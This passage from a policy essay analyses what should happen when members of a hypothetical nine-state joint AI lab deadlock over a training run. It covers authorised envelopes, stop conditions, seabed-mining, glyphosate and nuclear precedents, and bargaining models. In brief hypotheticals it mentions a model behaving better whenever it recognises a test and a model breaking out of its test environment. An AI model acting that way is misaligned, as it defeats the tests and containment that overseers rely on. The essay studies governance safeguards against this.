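Members have held no such vote on the next planned run. It will probably be larger than the last, and delaying it doesn't interrupt any work. Management might still argue that members authorised it when they adopted a research programme that mentioned it. Founders could prevent this by stating that approving a programme doesn't authorise the runs in it.

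Keeping a deployed model in service is different again, because its weights stay the same unless developers update it, the public may rely on it, and each day of use provides evidence about its safety. The risk can still grow as users connect the model to other software or find new ways to misuse it. Keeping the model in service makes sense if it has run for a year without serious trouble, but is much harder to justify if the dispute began with the discovery that criminals were using it.

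### What would an authorised envelope contain?

The case for letting a run in progress continue depends largely on how precisely members defined what they were approving. The table gives a hypothetical example of the limits members might authorise.

| Term | Illustrative limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning | Keeps the run from growing |
| Data | Listed sources and training tasks only | Prevents staff from adding new kinds of ability |
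| Tools | Running code in a sealed environment, without internet access | Limits what the model can damage during training |
| Tests | Hacking, biology and autonomy, after each tenth of the compute | Shows members what the model can do |
| Automatic stops | A failed or missed test, a broken limit or an expired approval | Halts the run without a vote |

The compute ceiling is the simplest term to check. If each of 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster reaches the ceiling in about 87 days. A limit in days alone would be easy to evade, since the lab could add chips. The count of operations should include those used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which can be much of the computing at that stage.

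Data and tools need their own limits because they can change a model's abilities without much extra compute. A team that added thousands of hacking exercises to the training data could produce a far more dangerous model while staying under the compute ceiling. The envelope should also specify how much time testers get and what tools they may give the model, because a brief attempt to draw out an ability may miss it.

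When a stop condition applies, the software saves a checkpoint and halts the run, so continuation becomes a freeze when the run reaches the limits of the envelope. Members then need six votes to restart it. A missed test has to count as a stop condition, or supporters could keep the run going by delaying the test.

An envelope covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. Suppose a member discovers that the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, and no stop condition covers this. The run is still inside its envelope, so the member must persuade five others to halt it. Members who approve a wide envelope because they trust themselves to step in later may be unable to.

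### Why isn't continuation neutral?

If training continues, the model changes while members argue, so continuing does not leave things as they are. The length of task that frontier systems can complete has recently doubled roughly every four months. At that pace, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/122) in *t* days, or about 1.4 over a 60-day deadlock. Systems that could do a ten-hour job at the start could do a 14-hour job at the end.

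This figure is an industry trend across successive models from several developers, who have often had more computing power and better methods each time. It doesn't predict how much one run will improve. A single run has a fixed budget, and might improve very little in its last weeks of pre-training or a great deal in a few days of reinforcement learning. Supporters of continuing can still use the figure, since the lab's rivals would be making this progress during a freeze.

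The financial argument for finishing also gets stronger each day that training continues. Halfway through the 87-day run, finishing it would cost about $209 million at the earlier illustrative rate of $4.8 million a day. If training continued for another 30 days while the members argued, the remaining cost would be about $65 million. A member that considered the run poor value when the dispute began could reasonably want to finish it by then, even if it had learned nothing new about the danger and the checkpoint had become more valuable to a thief.

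### Did the seabed's two-year rule work?

States have agreed before that an activity may go ahead without the rules they were supposed to write for it. The International Seabed Authority, which has more than 170 members, regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Under a 1994 agreement, a state whose company intends to mine can require the authority's 36-member council to finish the mining regulations within two years. If the council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must consider the application and provisionally approve it on the basis of the treaty, though members dispute whether it could still refuse.

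Nauru, a small Pacific state, invoked the rule in June 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with the regulations unfinished. Twelve days later, the council of the International Seabed Authority (2023) repeated that commercial mining "should not be carried out" without regulations. It did not decide what the two-year rule required, but promised to return to the question at its next meeting if anybody applied. Nobody had applied by then, perhaps because a mine approved under unfinished regulations would be hard to finance and easy to challenge in court.

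The council then aimed to finish in 2025. *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure* (Bottollier-Depois, 2025) reported that by July the council had gone line by line through a draft of 107 regulations but was still far from agreement. The talks will continue into 2027, and the authority has not authorised any commercial mining, according to *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (Research Institute for Sustainability, 2026).

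Opponents of mining gained most from the delay. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) says that 46 countries were calling for a moratorium or precautionary pause by July 2026. In practice, the delay had already given them one without their having to win a vote. Countries that mine the same metals on land also avoided new competition. The International Seabed Authority's timetable for the talks (2023) includes the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so one unresolved subject can hold up all the others.

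The two-year rule probably made the talks more urgent, but it hasn't produced regulations. It also apparently didn't give companies a clear enough right to mine for them to invest. A training run is different because it can continue without anyone applying for permission. If the default is to continue, the chips keep running after the deadline even if members are still disputing what the clause means.

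Work that the seabed authority had already approved did continue. Exploration contracts last 15 years, and the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) allows extensions of up to five years at a time if a company has made an honest effort but couldn't finish its preparations for reasons beyond its control. This arrangement resembles an authorised envelope. It kept the contracts in force, but many companies have spent much less on exploration than they had projected, which they attribute to the missing regulations. A joint lab that could finish its current run but had no prospect of starting another might similarly lose staff and money.

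### What happened when the United States went ahead alone?

The United States is not a member of the seabed authority, and a 1980 law allows it to license its own companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up this licensing. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency in charge, changed its rules on 21 January 2026 so that companies could apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together.

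The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the subsidiary's sister companies hold exploration contracts from the international authority for part of this area.

By early November 2026, The Metals Company still had no mining permit. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) gives mid-December as the expected date for a decision on the licence and permit. But according to the company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026), NOAA will then decide only whether to certify the application, which would confirm that the company has the necessary money and technology and that its plan meets the law's requirements. The company expects the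 permit itself before it commissions its offshore collection equipment, planned for the last quarter of 2027. Conservation groups are already suing over NOAA's certification of the same subsidiary's exploration application, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

The American route has therefore been slow too, about 20 months after the company announced plans to use it. A state that left a joint AI lab could move much faster if it already had data centres and researchers who knew the lab's methods.

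The threat of unilateral mining has pressured the authority, but it hasn't produced agreement either. According to Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*, the authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said in March 2026 that she wanted to finish the regulations that year, partly in reaction to Trump's policy. Emma Wilson of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, which wants a moratorium, replied that adopting the regulations would not bring companies and states back from the American route. She counted more than 30 unresolved disagreements in the draft.

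The authority has also struggled to investigate companies that hold its contracts. In January 2026 Carvalho asked 21 contractors about possible breaches of their obligations. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company took the authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, in the first contentious proceedings brought there, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). In July the chamber ordered the authority to give the subsidiaries information about the procedure behind its inquiry, and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute.

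Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports Greenpeace's claim that the American applications drew on data the subsidiaries collected under their international contracts. A joint lab could have a similar dispute if one of its contractors also worked for a non-member. The lab would need to settle who may use its data and methods before a deadlock gave anyone a reason to take them elsewhere.

### Who decided on glyphosate?

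The EU's approval of glyphosate, its most widely used weedkiller, was due to expire on 15 December 2023. This case is closer to a dispute over a deployed model, because farmers were already using the product. The European Commission proposed renewing the approval for ten years. To accept or reject the proposal, member states needed a qualified majority of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population, according to Agence Europe's *Reauthorisation of glyphosate, EU countries invited to vote again in November*. They reached no such majority for or against it in October, and neither did an appeal committee on 16 November.

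Spain, Poland and Sweden were among the countries that voted for renewal, while Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against it, according to Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023). Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands abstained. These five have more than half of the EU's population, so their abstentions alone kept either side from reaching 65% of the population.

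EU law calls this result "no opinion" and leaves the decision to the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Daily News, 16 November 2023* (2023) announced that the Commission now had to decide before glyphosate's approval expired. Read literally, this required the Commission to decide but not to renew, so the default was to delegate the decision to it. The Commission renewed the approval for ten years, with conditions and restrictions. Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year* (2022) reports that a deadlock in 2022 also ended in continuation, when the Commission extended the approval by one year.

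Manufacturers and farmers benefited because sales and use could continue throughout. The governments that abstained probably benefited too, because they avoided both voting for a controversial pesticide and taking it away from their farmers.

The procedure did not produce agreement. The Commission brought the appeal committee the same proposal that had failed in October, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years* (2023). Since a second failure would let the Commission decide alone, it had little reason to offer the abstaining states a compromise.

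Safe Food Advocacy Europe's *The EC adopts the renewal of glyphosate for 10 years* (2023) objects that the EU's food safety agency had found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of 23 proposed uses, and had not considered the dietary risk to consumers. The Commission called the agencies' assessments comprehensive. Although opponents of the renewal prevented a majority, they could not stop it or make the Commission answer their objections first.

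The Commission was also supposed to decide on genetically modified crops when ministers couldn't, but it held back for years. The expiry date on glyphosate's approval probably explains much of the difference. If the Commission did nothing about a new crop, the crop stayed off the market and few people noticed, but doing nothing about glyphosate risked removing a product that farmers already used. A joint lab that leaves deadlocks to its director should set a date for the decision, or the director might avoid it for as long as inaction is easier.

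### Will members who like the status quo stall?

The opponents of seabed mining and the people who wanted to keep using glyphosate both preferred the status quo, so they had little reason to hurry. Stalling is therefore a problem under a freeze too. But if training continues during a dispute, its supporters only have to stall until the run ends, which is about 44 days if the dispute starts halfway through the 87-day run.

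The envelope limits what supporters of continuing can gain. If a test is required after every tenth of the compute, the run can continue for about nine days before it needs another passing result, so supporters have a reason to get the tests done on time. If the results stay good, the run continues to the end, as six members originally agreed.

Because a missed test halts the run, members who object to the run have a reason to delay testing. They might withhold their experts or dispute the method. Members should therefore choose the testers when they approve the envelope, along with substitutes in case the first team is unavailable.

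Unlike a training run, a deployment has no built-in end, so members who want to keep a model in service could stall for years. The founders could give each deployment approval an expiry date, as the EU does with pesticides. If the director could renew the approval alone, supporters could still wait for that decision instead of compromising. If only the members could renew it, supporters would need six votes before the expiry date, and objectors could end the service by stalling.

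## What would automatic dissolution leave behind?

A freeze and continuation both keep the lab in existence, but if a deadlock dissolves it, members must settle who gets what. The treaty would need to set the terms in advance, because states that can't agree on a training run are unlikely to agree on how to break up the lab. Without such terms, most of what the lab has built would probably stay with the states that host its machines.

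### Which assets can members divide?

| Asset | What members can do with it | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Copy them | Members with enough chips to use them |
| Training code | Copy it | Members whose engineers know it |
| Training data | Copy it where licences and privacy law allow | Members with similar data of their own |
| Chips and data centres | Divide them on paper | Host states |
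| Staff knowledge | Hire the staff | Members with good jobs to offer |
| Contracts | Transfer them if the other party agrees | Members the suppliers already deal with |
| Deployed services | Give them to one operator or close them | The operator |

Nine states can't usefully split a model into nine parts, because a ninth of the weights does nothing by itself, but each can have a copy of the whole file. Withholding the optimiser state would not delay a competent team for long, since its engineers could restart training at a low learning rate and rebuild what was missing.

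Chips are easy to count and divide, but a divided cluster is much less useful for a large run. In the earlier illustration, 100,000 chips needed 87 days for a full run, so they could finish the second half in about 43. Suppose half the chips are in the United States, as Forethought proposes, and the other eight founders host equal shares of the rest. The United States could finish the second half alone in 87 days, while each of the others would need about 23 months. The eight could match the American pace only by pooling their chips, so a lab of nine might well split into two.

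Ownership and liability may also be unclear. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the lab owns its models and other intellectual property, but the draft doesn't specify who would own them after the lab dissolves. Transferring these rights to a company would require a two-thirds vote, which deadlocked members might not reach. Former members would also need to know who pays if a model harms someone after the lab has dissolved.

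### What happened when Britain and the United States split?

The closest precedent is the end of British-American nuclear collaboration after the Second World War. In August 1943 the two governments agreed at Quebec to pool their work on an atomic bomb. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reproduces the text, which says that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. The plants were therefore built in the United States, and Britain contributed early research and some of its best scientists.

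On paper, the collaboration would continue by default. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill recorded that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died seven months later. The promise didn't bind his successors, and American officials couldn't find their copy of it.

The joint committee that supervised the collaboration deadlocked in April 1946. The State Department's adviser on atomic energy describes the dispute in a memorandum (Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*). Britain wanted information for the large reactors it had decided to build. The American members, with Canadian support, objected that they would have to report any new arrangement to the United Nations, where talks on international control of atomic energy were under way. The committee referred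 the matter back to the governments. President Truman then told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that the "full and effective cooperation" they had promised in November 1945 covered only basic science.

Congress settled the question with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), which cut off the flow of secret nuclear data to other countries. As the host state, the United States kept both the plants and the papers. According to *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (Piccolo, 2023), British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, could no longer read even their own reports.

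Britain did have one asset that the Americans needed, its share of uranium ore. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Britain soon had far more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. The United States reopened negotiations late in 1947, and under the settlement of January 1948 it received most of the available ore. In return, Arneson records, the two countries resumed exchanging information in nine areas, though the Americans shared less than Britain wanted. A member that made essential chip equipment might have similar leverage after a joint AI lab broke up, even if it hosted few of the chips.

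The dates don't fit very well with the claim that the McMahon Act drove Britain to build its own bomb.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1944 | British scientists in Washington plan a national atomic research establishment |
| October 1945 | Attlee announces the establishment |
| December 1945 | British ministers approve a plant to produce plutonium |
| July 1946 | Britain's military chiefs recommend acquiring atomic bombs |
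| August 1946 | Truman signs the McMahon Act |
| January 1947 | The Act takes effect, and a week later British ministers decide to build a bomb |
| October 1952 | Britain tests its first bomb |

Britain had approved plutonium production eight months before Truman signed the Act. The British programme was one reason for American reluctance, since officials worried about plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. The break probably strengthened the case for the formal decision in 1947 to build a bomb, though Britain would quite possibly have built one anyway. Attlee later explained that before NATO existed, Britain couldn't be sure that the United States would not return to isolationism.

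The break more clearly made the programme harder. British engineers had to build a new uranium plant because the Act banned exports of the material they needed. They also gave up helium as a reactor coolant because its main source was the United States. Britain tested its bomb almost six years after deciding to build it. A month later, the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb.

Restoring the partnership was also slow. In talks that began in 1949, Britain offered to stop making bombs in return for a full exchange of information and American bombs under British control. The talks ended because of opposition in Washington and the arrest of the spy Klaus Fuchs, who was working at the British research establishment. General sharing did not resume until 1958.

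A joint AI lab could break into competing programmes much faster, because a model is easier to take home than the plutonium factories that British scientists had to leave behind. The 14-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier example would fit on one large hard drive. Data centres, like the factories, are hard to move, so the host state would again have the advantage there.

### Copy, delete or hold in trust?

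The founders could write any of three settlements for the weights into the treaty.

| Settlement | Who gains most | What others can check | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member takes a copy | Members with chips and engineers | That all the copies match, but not how members use them | Up to nine programmes start level |
| The lab deletes all copies | Members who feared the model, and outside rivals | That known copies are gone, but not that none is hidden | Members who want the model must train it again |
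| A trustee holds the weights | Members with few chips | Who has used the trustee's copy | The model stays frozen, but members can train others |

**Copies.** Giving each of the nine members a copy would let any of them proceed alone, even though the lab needed six votes to proceed. The division seems fair because everyone gets an identical file, which a hash would confirm, but it favours the members who want to continue. In a five-to-four deadlock, all five supporters could continue training without the lab's tests or limits. The four who wanted to stop would lose more than if the lab had continued, because then they would have had only one run to watch.

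The same goes for releasing the weights to the public. This is the unilateralist's curse again, since the most optimistic of the nine members could decide for everyone. More copies also give thieves more targets. If each copy had an independent 5% chance of theft in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft among the nine copies would be 37%.

Identical copies could also make the race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know they are exactly level take no precautions. Real members wouldn't stay level for long, since some have far more chips, but the gap that returned would favour the member that was strongest to begin with.

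Members who considered the model dangerous would prefer to delete it, provided they could trust that the deletion was complete. An inspector can confirm that a drive is blank, but not that there are no copies elsewhere. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares checks on a decommissioned data centre with those under START, the American-Soviet treaties on strategic nuclear weapons. The comparison works better for the data centre than for the model's files, because a copy of a model is much easier to hide than a missile.

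Splitting the encryption key among the members would help. If unlocking the weights takes six of nine key shares, the four members who wanted to stop could make the encrypted weights unreadable by destroying their own shares, without having to trust the others. Only five shares would remain. But any four members could also delete the model this way without a vote. Destroying shares won't work if a host has already made an unencrypted copy. The lab would also need to find smaller models that staff had trained on the original's outputs, since these may retain some of its abilities.

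Deletion leaves the staff's knowledge intact. Some of this is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis) recounts that American designers at the Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952, had access to everything Los Alamos had written about nuclear weapons, yet their first two tests failed. Inexperience wasn't the only cause, since they were also trying unusual designs. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, developing the weapons again would partly mean reinventing them.

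Other developers would probably hire the AI researchers who left a joint lab, so their skills would stay in use. Dennis also points out that tacit knowledge becomes less important as a technique matures. Copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but researchers now buy a machine for it. Much of the skill in training a model may similarly be built into standard software. Deletion would then delay a well-equipped member by little more than the time needed to repeat the training run.

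That time would differ greatly between members. With half the original chips, the United States could repeat the 87-day run in about six months. A founder with a sixteenth of them would need almost four years. Unless the treaty also banned repeating the run, deletion would leave weaker members further behind than copying would.

Former members could try to keep the lab's staff in safer work. *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It mentions the International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of a 1991 American programme to secure and dismantle weapons in former Soviet states. The centre paid weapons scientists in those states to do civilian research. A similar fund for AI researchers would have to compete with salaries at private developers, which would be much harder than competing with the collapsed Soviet weapons industry.

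**A trustee.** Members who still hoped to agree one day could give the weights to a separate body, such as a foundation in a neutral state or an existing international organisation. The trustee would need its own legal status and enough money to operate after the members stopped contributing to the lab. Protecting the weights from governments that wanted them would be expensive, even though storing them is cheap.

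The trustee would also need a rule for releasing the weights. If six of the nine former members had to agree, the model would stay locked until they did. It would become outdated just as it would under a freeze, although the lab would no longer exist. The founders could set a date on which the trustee destroys the key shares, unless six former members vote to keep them.

The British-American collaboration offers a partial precedent for a trustee. The two countries and Canada had set up a joint agency in 1944 to buy uranium, and by the end of the war it controlled 97% of the world's supply. The agency and the committee above it survived the break because both sides still needed ore, but the governments had to negotiate separately over who should get it. A trustee for weights could protect a model while former members talked, but it couldn't hold their chips or stop them from training new models.

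Deployed services need a different arrangement, because someone must keep watching for misuse and fixing faults. If the trustee did this, it would need engineers, chips and a way to settle disputes about the service, so the members would have rebuilt a smaller version of the lab they had just dissolved. Closing the services after a notice period would be simpler, though hard on customers.

### When is it better to end the lab?

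Dissolution frees members from a project they no longer support. If the run continues, the four objectors may have to keep paying for something they consider dangerous, and if it is frozen, the five supporters may have to keep paying for idle chips. Neither group should have to do so forever. The prospect of losing the lab may also make members more willing to compromise.

A right to withdraw would give a dissatisfied state much of the freedom that dissolution would, without ending the lab for everyone else. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty includes a process for orderly withdrawal. Automatic dissolution is a disproportionate response to a dispute over one training run, but it is easier to justify when members have long failed to agree on whether the lab should do its main work.

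Partners can also end one part of a project and keep the rest. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) began in 2017 as a programme to replace French, German and Spanish fighter jets. In June 2026 France and Germany abandoned the joint aircraft, which was part of a $115 billion effort (Singsit, 2026, *Germany, France abandon $115bn new-generation fighter jet programme*). The French manufacturer Dassault and its partner Airbus had been unable to work together, and two mediators had failed to help. A German official still expected work to continue on the network that would connect aircraft and drones (Daily Sabah, *France, Germany scrap joint fighter jet project amid industry dispute*).

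FCAS offers little guidance on dividing a finished technology, since the partners had no finished aircraft to divide. But it suggests that a joint lab could end its training programme and keep a shared team for testing models or protecting data centres. A joint lab may also have a partner like Dassault, whose head insisted that it could build the aircraft alone. A partner with the skills to continue by itself has less to lose from a break-up, and in an AI lab that partner may also host the chips.

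The worst time to dissolve a lab would be during an emergency. Suppose the deadlock began because a model had broken out of its test environment. The engineers who understood the problem would be looking for new jobs while their governments argued over who should get the model. Any member that expected dissolution would also have a reason to copy the checkpoint before the others did, much as depositors rush to withdraw their money from a bank they think is failing.

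Former partners would know a great deal about one another's data centres and what each could build. MIRI warns that states which recognise the danger of superintelligence might take military action against others trying to build it. If a state had just voted to stop a training run and a former partner then resumed it, that state would have unusually good information for such an attack.

A caretaker period would reduce these dangers. When the deadline passed, training would halt and the lab would make no new copies of the weights. Security staff and the people monitoring deployed models would stay in their jobs, and a reserve that members had funded at the start would guarantee their pay. Services would continue within their existing limits unless a stop condition applied. The break-up would therefore begin with a freeze, and the members would have to bear its costs until they had closed or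 handed over each part of the lab.

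## How does each default change members' willingness to agree?

Members negotiating before a deadline know what will happen if they fail, so a default can change their behaviour even if it never takes effect. A member's disagreement payoff is what it gets if there is no agreement. A member that would do well under a freeze can turn down a mediocre offer, and the others know this, so they have to offer it more.

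### Who gets the better deal?

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out what two rational people should agree on when they could cooperate in several ways. He measured each side's gain relative to not cooperating, and required the agreement to meet conditions including that no other agreement is better for both, that removing options they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice, and that they gain equally if their positions are symmetrical. Only the agreement with the largest product of the two gains always meets these conditions. If the two sides can pay each other, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what is left of the total after both disagreement payoffs are subtracted.

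Suppose a joint lab would produce 100 units of value if two members agreed on a training plan. Member A wants speed and member C wants caution. Under a freeze, A would get 10 units and C would get 40. Agreeing would therefore add 50 units. If they split that gain equally, A gets 35 in total and C gets 65. The table repeats the calculation for the other defaults, also with invented payoffs.

| Default | A and C without agreement | Gain from agreeing | A and C with agreement |
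|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 10 and 40 | 50 | 35 and 65 |
| Continuation | 40 and 10 | 50 | 65 and 35 |
| Dissolution | 20 and 0 | 80 | 60 and 40 |

If *a* and *c* are the two disagreement payoffs, A's share is (100 + *a* − *c*)/2. Only the difference between the payoffs affects the split, so a default that hurts both sides can still favour one of them. Dissolution would leave the two with less in total than a freeze or continuation. But with dissolution as the default, A's share is almost as large as with continuation, because C would get nothing if the lab dissolved. A might be the state that hosts the machines.

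In this model, A and C agree under all three defaults, so the default changes only the terms of the deal. Nash assumed that negotiators are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences, which leaves them no reason to deadlock. Switching from a freeze to continuation moves 30 units from C to A, which gives both good reason to fight over the deadlock clause when they write the treaty.

Real negotiations also take time, and waiting may hurt one side more than the other. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a house worth £50,000 to its owner and £70,000 to a buyer. They will probably settle on £60,000 if they are equally patient, but the price could be £69,000 if the buyer is desperate and the owner is in no hurry.

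A freeze puts more pressure on A to settle, because A loses the progress it wants while C already has the halt it asked for. If the run continues, the pressure shifts to C, which has to win concessions before the run finishes. Members can prepare for this pressure. Muthoo mentions that the British government had the Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before its confrontation with the miners' union. A could keep chips and researchers at home, so that a freeze of the joint lab would hurt it less. But if every member did this, none would be in a hurry to settle.

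### What if members can't share out the benefits?

A and C can split the gain equally only if A can compensate C. Suppose the disputed run would bring A 88 units and C only 12. To reach the 35–65 split under a freeze, A would have to give C 53 units. C would accept anything above 28, because it would then have more than the 40 it gets from a freeze.

When members can't share the benefits, the default determines whether they agree. Suppose A can't pay. Under a freeze, C refuses the run because it would get 12 instead of 40, and the two lose the 50 units they could have gained. Tossing a coin between running and freezing wouldn't help, because C would still expect less than 40. C would accept the run under continuation, where it would otherwise get 10, and under dissolution, where it would otherwise get nothing.

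Members can compensate each other without money. In one of Nash's examples, two people with no cash trade one's book, whip, ball and bat for the other's pen, toy and knife, and both gain because they value the objects differently. A could offer C computing time, early access to models or a bigger say in the choice of testers.

Some losses are hard to compensate in any form. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf 1988) lists three situations in which side payments fail. A loss may be impossible to measure, as when a government feels that it is giving up sovereignty. Its size or timing may be unknown. Or every available option may produce an overall loss, while the members still bargain as if they could all avoid losing. C's worry about a dangerous model mostly fits the second situation. A can't easily offer fair compensation for a risk that one side puts at 1% and the other at 20%.

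### Can a harsh freeze lead to more training?

In a joint lab, the management would often write the plan that members vote on. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies what happens when one party controls the proposal. It considers officials such as school superintendents, who want the largest budget they can get and propose one to local voters. The voters can only approve it or accept a fallback that the law has fixed in advance.

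Suppose the members of the nine-state lab are voting on a compute limit from 0 to 10. Each prefers a different whole number from 1 to 9 and judges a proposal by its distance from that number. Raising the limit takes six votes. The five members who prefer 5 or more will support a moderate increase, so the member who prefers 4 casts the deciding vote.

If the default is a complete freeze, at 0, the outcome without agreement is four points from what this member wants, so it will accept any limit up to 8, which is equally far away. If the default is a partial freeze, at 3, that outcome is only one point from what it wants, so it will accept nothing above 5. Managers who want as much compute as possible can therefore get 8 under a complete freeze but only 5 under a partial one.

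Managers who want as little compute as possible need the vote of the member who prefers 6, because a reduction also takes six votes. These managers gain most when the default limit is high. The table shows the resulting limit when each kind of manager writes the proposal.

| Default limit | Managers want the most | Managers want the least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 |
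| 10 | 10 | 2 |

A state that insists on a complete freeze for safety should find out who will draft the plan to end it. If the drafters want speed, the lab could end up doing more training than it would under a milder default.

Some evidence for this comes from Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval to spend above a legal limit. The limit depended on a district's finances in 1916 and was zero in many districts, so rejecting a budget could leave schools with no local tax money. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this guarantee sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Two of the researchers had devised the theory they were testing, but they hadn't designed the change in the law.

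Governments have more ways to respond to a proposal than Oregon's voters did. They can make a counter-proposal, or refuse and wait for a better plan, and either response weakens whoever wrote the first plan. Founders who want a complete freeze could therefore let any member put an amendment to the vote. A single take-it-or-leave-it vote just before the deadline would be the worst arrangement, because it would give the drafters the most power.

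The deciding member might also refuse a limit of 8 out of resentment, since it would be no better off than under a freeze. In laboratory ultimatum games, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Players often reject very low offers, even though this costs them money. So managers would probably have to stop somewhat short of 8.

The same theory implies that expiry dates can strengthen whoever drafts the renewal. When Congress was considering laws in the 1970s that would make federal programmes lapse unless it renewed them, Romer and Rosenthal warned that such laws could strengthen the agencies whose budgets they were meant to control, because legislators wouldn't want a popular programme to lose all its funding. A joint lab would have a similar problem if its approval of a widely used model expired unless members renewed it. Whoever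 drafted the renewal could add a larger training run to it, and members might accept the run to keep the model available.

### Why do members keep limits that no longer suit them?

When states negotiate to set up a joint lab, failure to agree means there is no lab, so each will join only if it expects to benefit. Once the lab exists, failure to agree usually leaves existing policy in force. If changing a policy takes unanimity or close to it, one or a few members who still prefer the policy can keep it in place long after circumstances have changed. Scharpf calls this the joint-decision trap.

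His main example is the European Community's agricultural policy, which guaranteed farmers prices far above world levels. Farmers produced more than they could sell, and the subsidies grew from about 6 billion European currency units in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Every government could see the problem, but reform needed unanimous agreement and some governments benefited from the old rules. Even in 1984, when the Community was running out of money and Britain was threatening to leave, the members agreed only on milk quotas and some changes to payments at the borders. West Germany promptly gave its farmers national subsidies to make up for their losses.

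The nine-member lab has a milder version of this trap. Any change needs six votes, so no proposal can move a limit that is already between 4 and 6. If all nine had to agree, members could not change any limit from 1 to 9. Training methods keep improving, so a limit that was sensible when set might be far too loose two years later.

The trap is worse if members have also given up the right to act alone. Scharpf points out that states in this position can fail to agree on a joint solution and still not be allowed to try their own. A ban on national training would put members of a joint lab in this position. There are good reasons for such a ban, but under it a deadlock over, say, a model for detecting cyberattacks could leave every member without one.

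Scharpf adds that members who distrust how an organisation divides its costs and benefits may use their votes on other matters to get a better share. In a joint lab, a dispute over money could therefore lead a government to block a training run it considered safe.

Members may even vote against changes they agree with. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) analyses negotiations in which today's decision becomes tomorrow's default. Suppose C is satisfied with a new set of tests and thinks a larger run would be safe this year. If the larger size then stays the limit until members change it, C votes no because it might be unable to reduce the limit next year. Similarly, A could refuse a temporary reduction that it thinks is sensible, because it may not get the old limit back.

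In one model, two players repeatedly choose between two policies, and both must agree to change the current one. Changing conditions shift both players' preferences in the same direction. In one example, both players favour the same policy on average, though one only barely. Their preferences conflict 34% of the time, but they vote for opposite policies 77% of the time.

The gap is so large because each player's caution reinforces the other's. If a player expects frequent disagreement, it expects the current policy to last, so it will give up more today to keep a favourable one in place, which makes disagreement even more frequent. If the players care enough about the future and differ enough to begin with, they almost never agree on a change, even when both would benefit from it.

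*Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2018) finds that the effect grows with the degree of consensus an institution requires and with the volatility of its environment. This should worry the founders of a joint frontier AI lab, because a lab that needed six votes out of nine would require a high degree of consensus in a very volatile environment. Under simple majority rule the effect can disappear, because one pivotal voter can always change the policy back.

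A rule that founders wrote to favour caution can have the opposite effect. Suppose that halting a run takes only five votes but restarting it takes seven. A member that would accept a short halt may vote against it because restarting would be hard. In the 2011 model, a rule that favours one policy can lead the players to adopt it less often.

If the default is fixed in advance, a vote no longer changes the starting point for the next one, and the extra disagreement disappears. The lab could approve a larger limit for a single run and then return automatically to its standard limit. C could vote for a run it considered safe without having to win another vote to lower the limit again.

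The standard limit shouldn't be zero, though, or whoever drafted the next plan would again have a strong threat. In the example, a fixed limit of 5 avoids both problems, but it becomes outdated. Dziuda and Loeper suggest linking a fixed default to changing conditions, as many countries link benefits to inflation. A joint lab might link its limit to the largest run that has passed an agreed set of safety tests, but members would then have a reason to argue about the tests.

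### Does a painful default force agreement?

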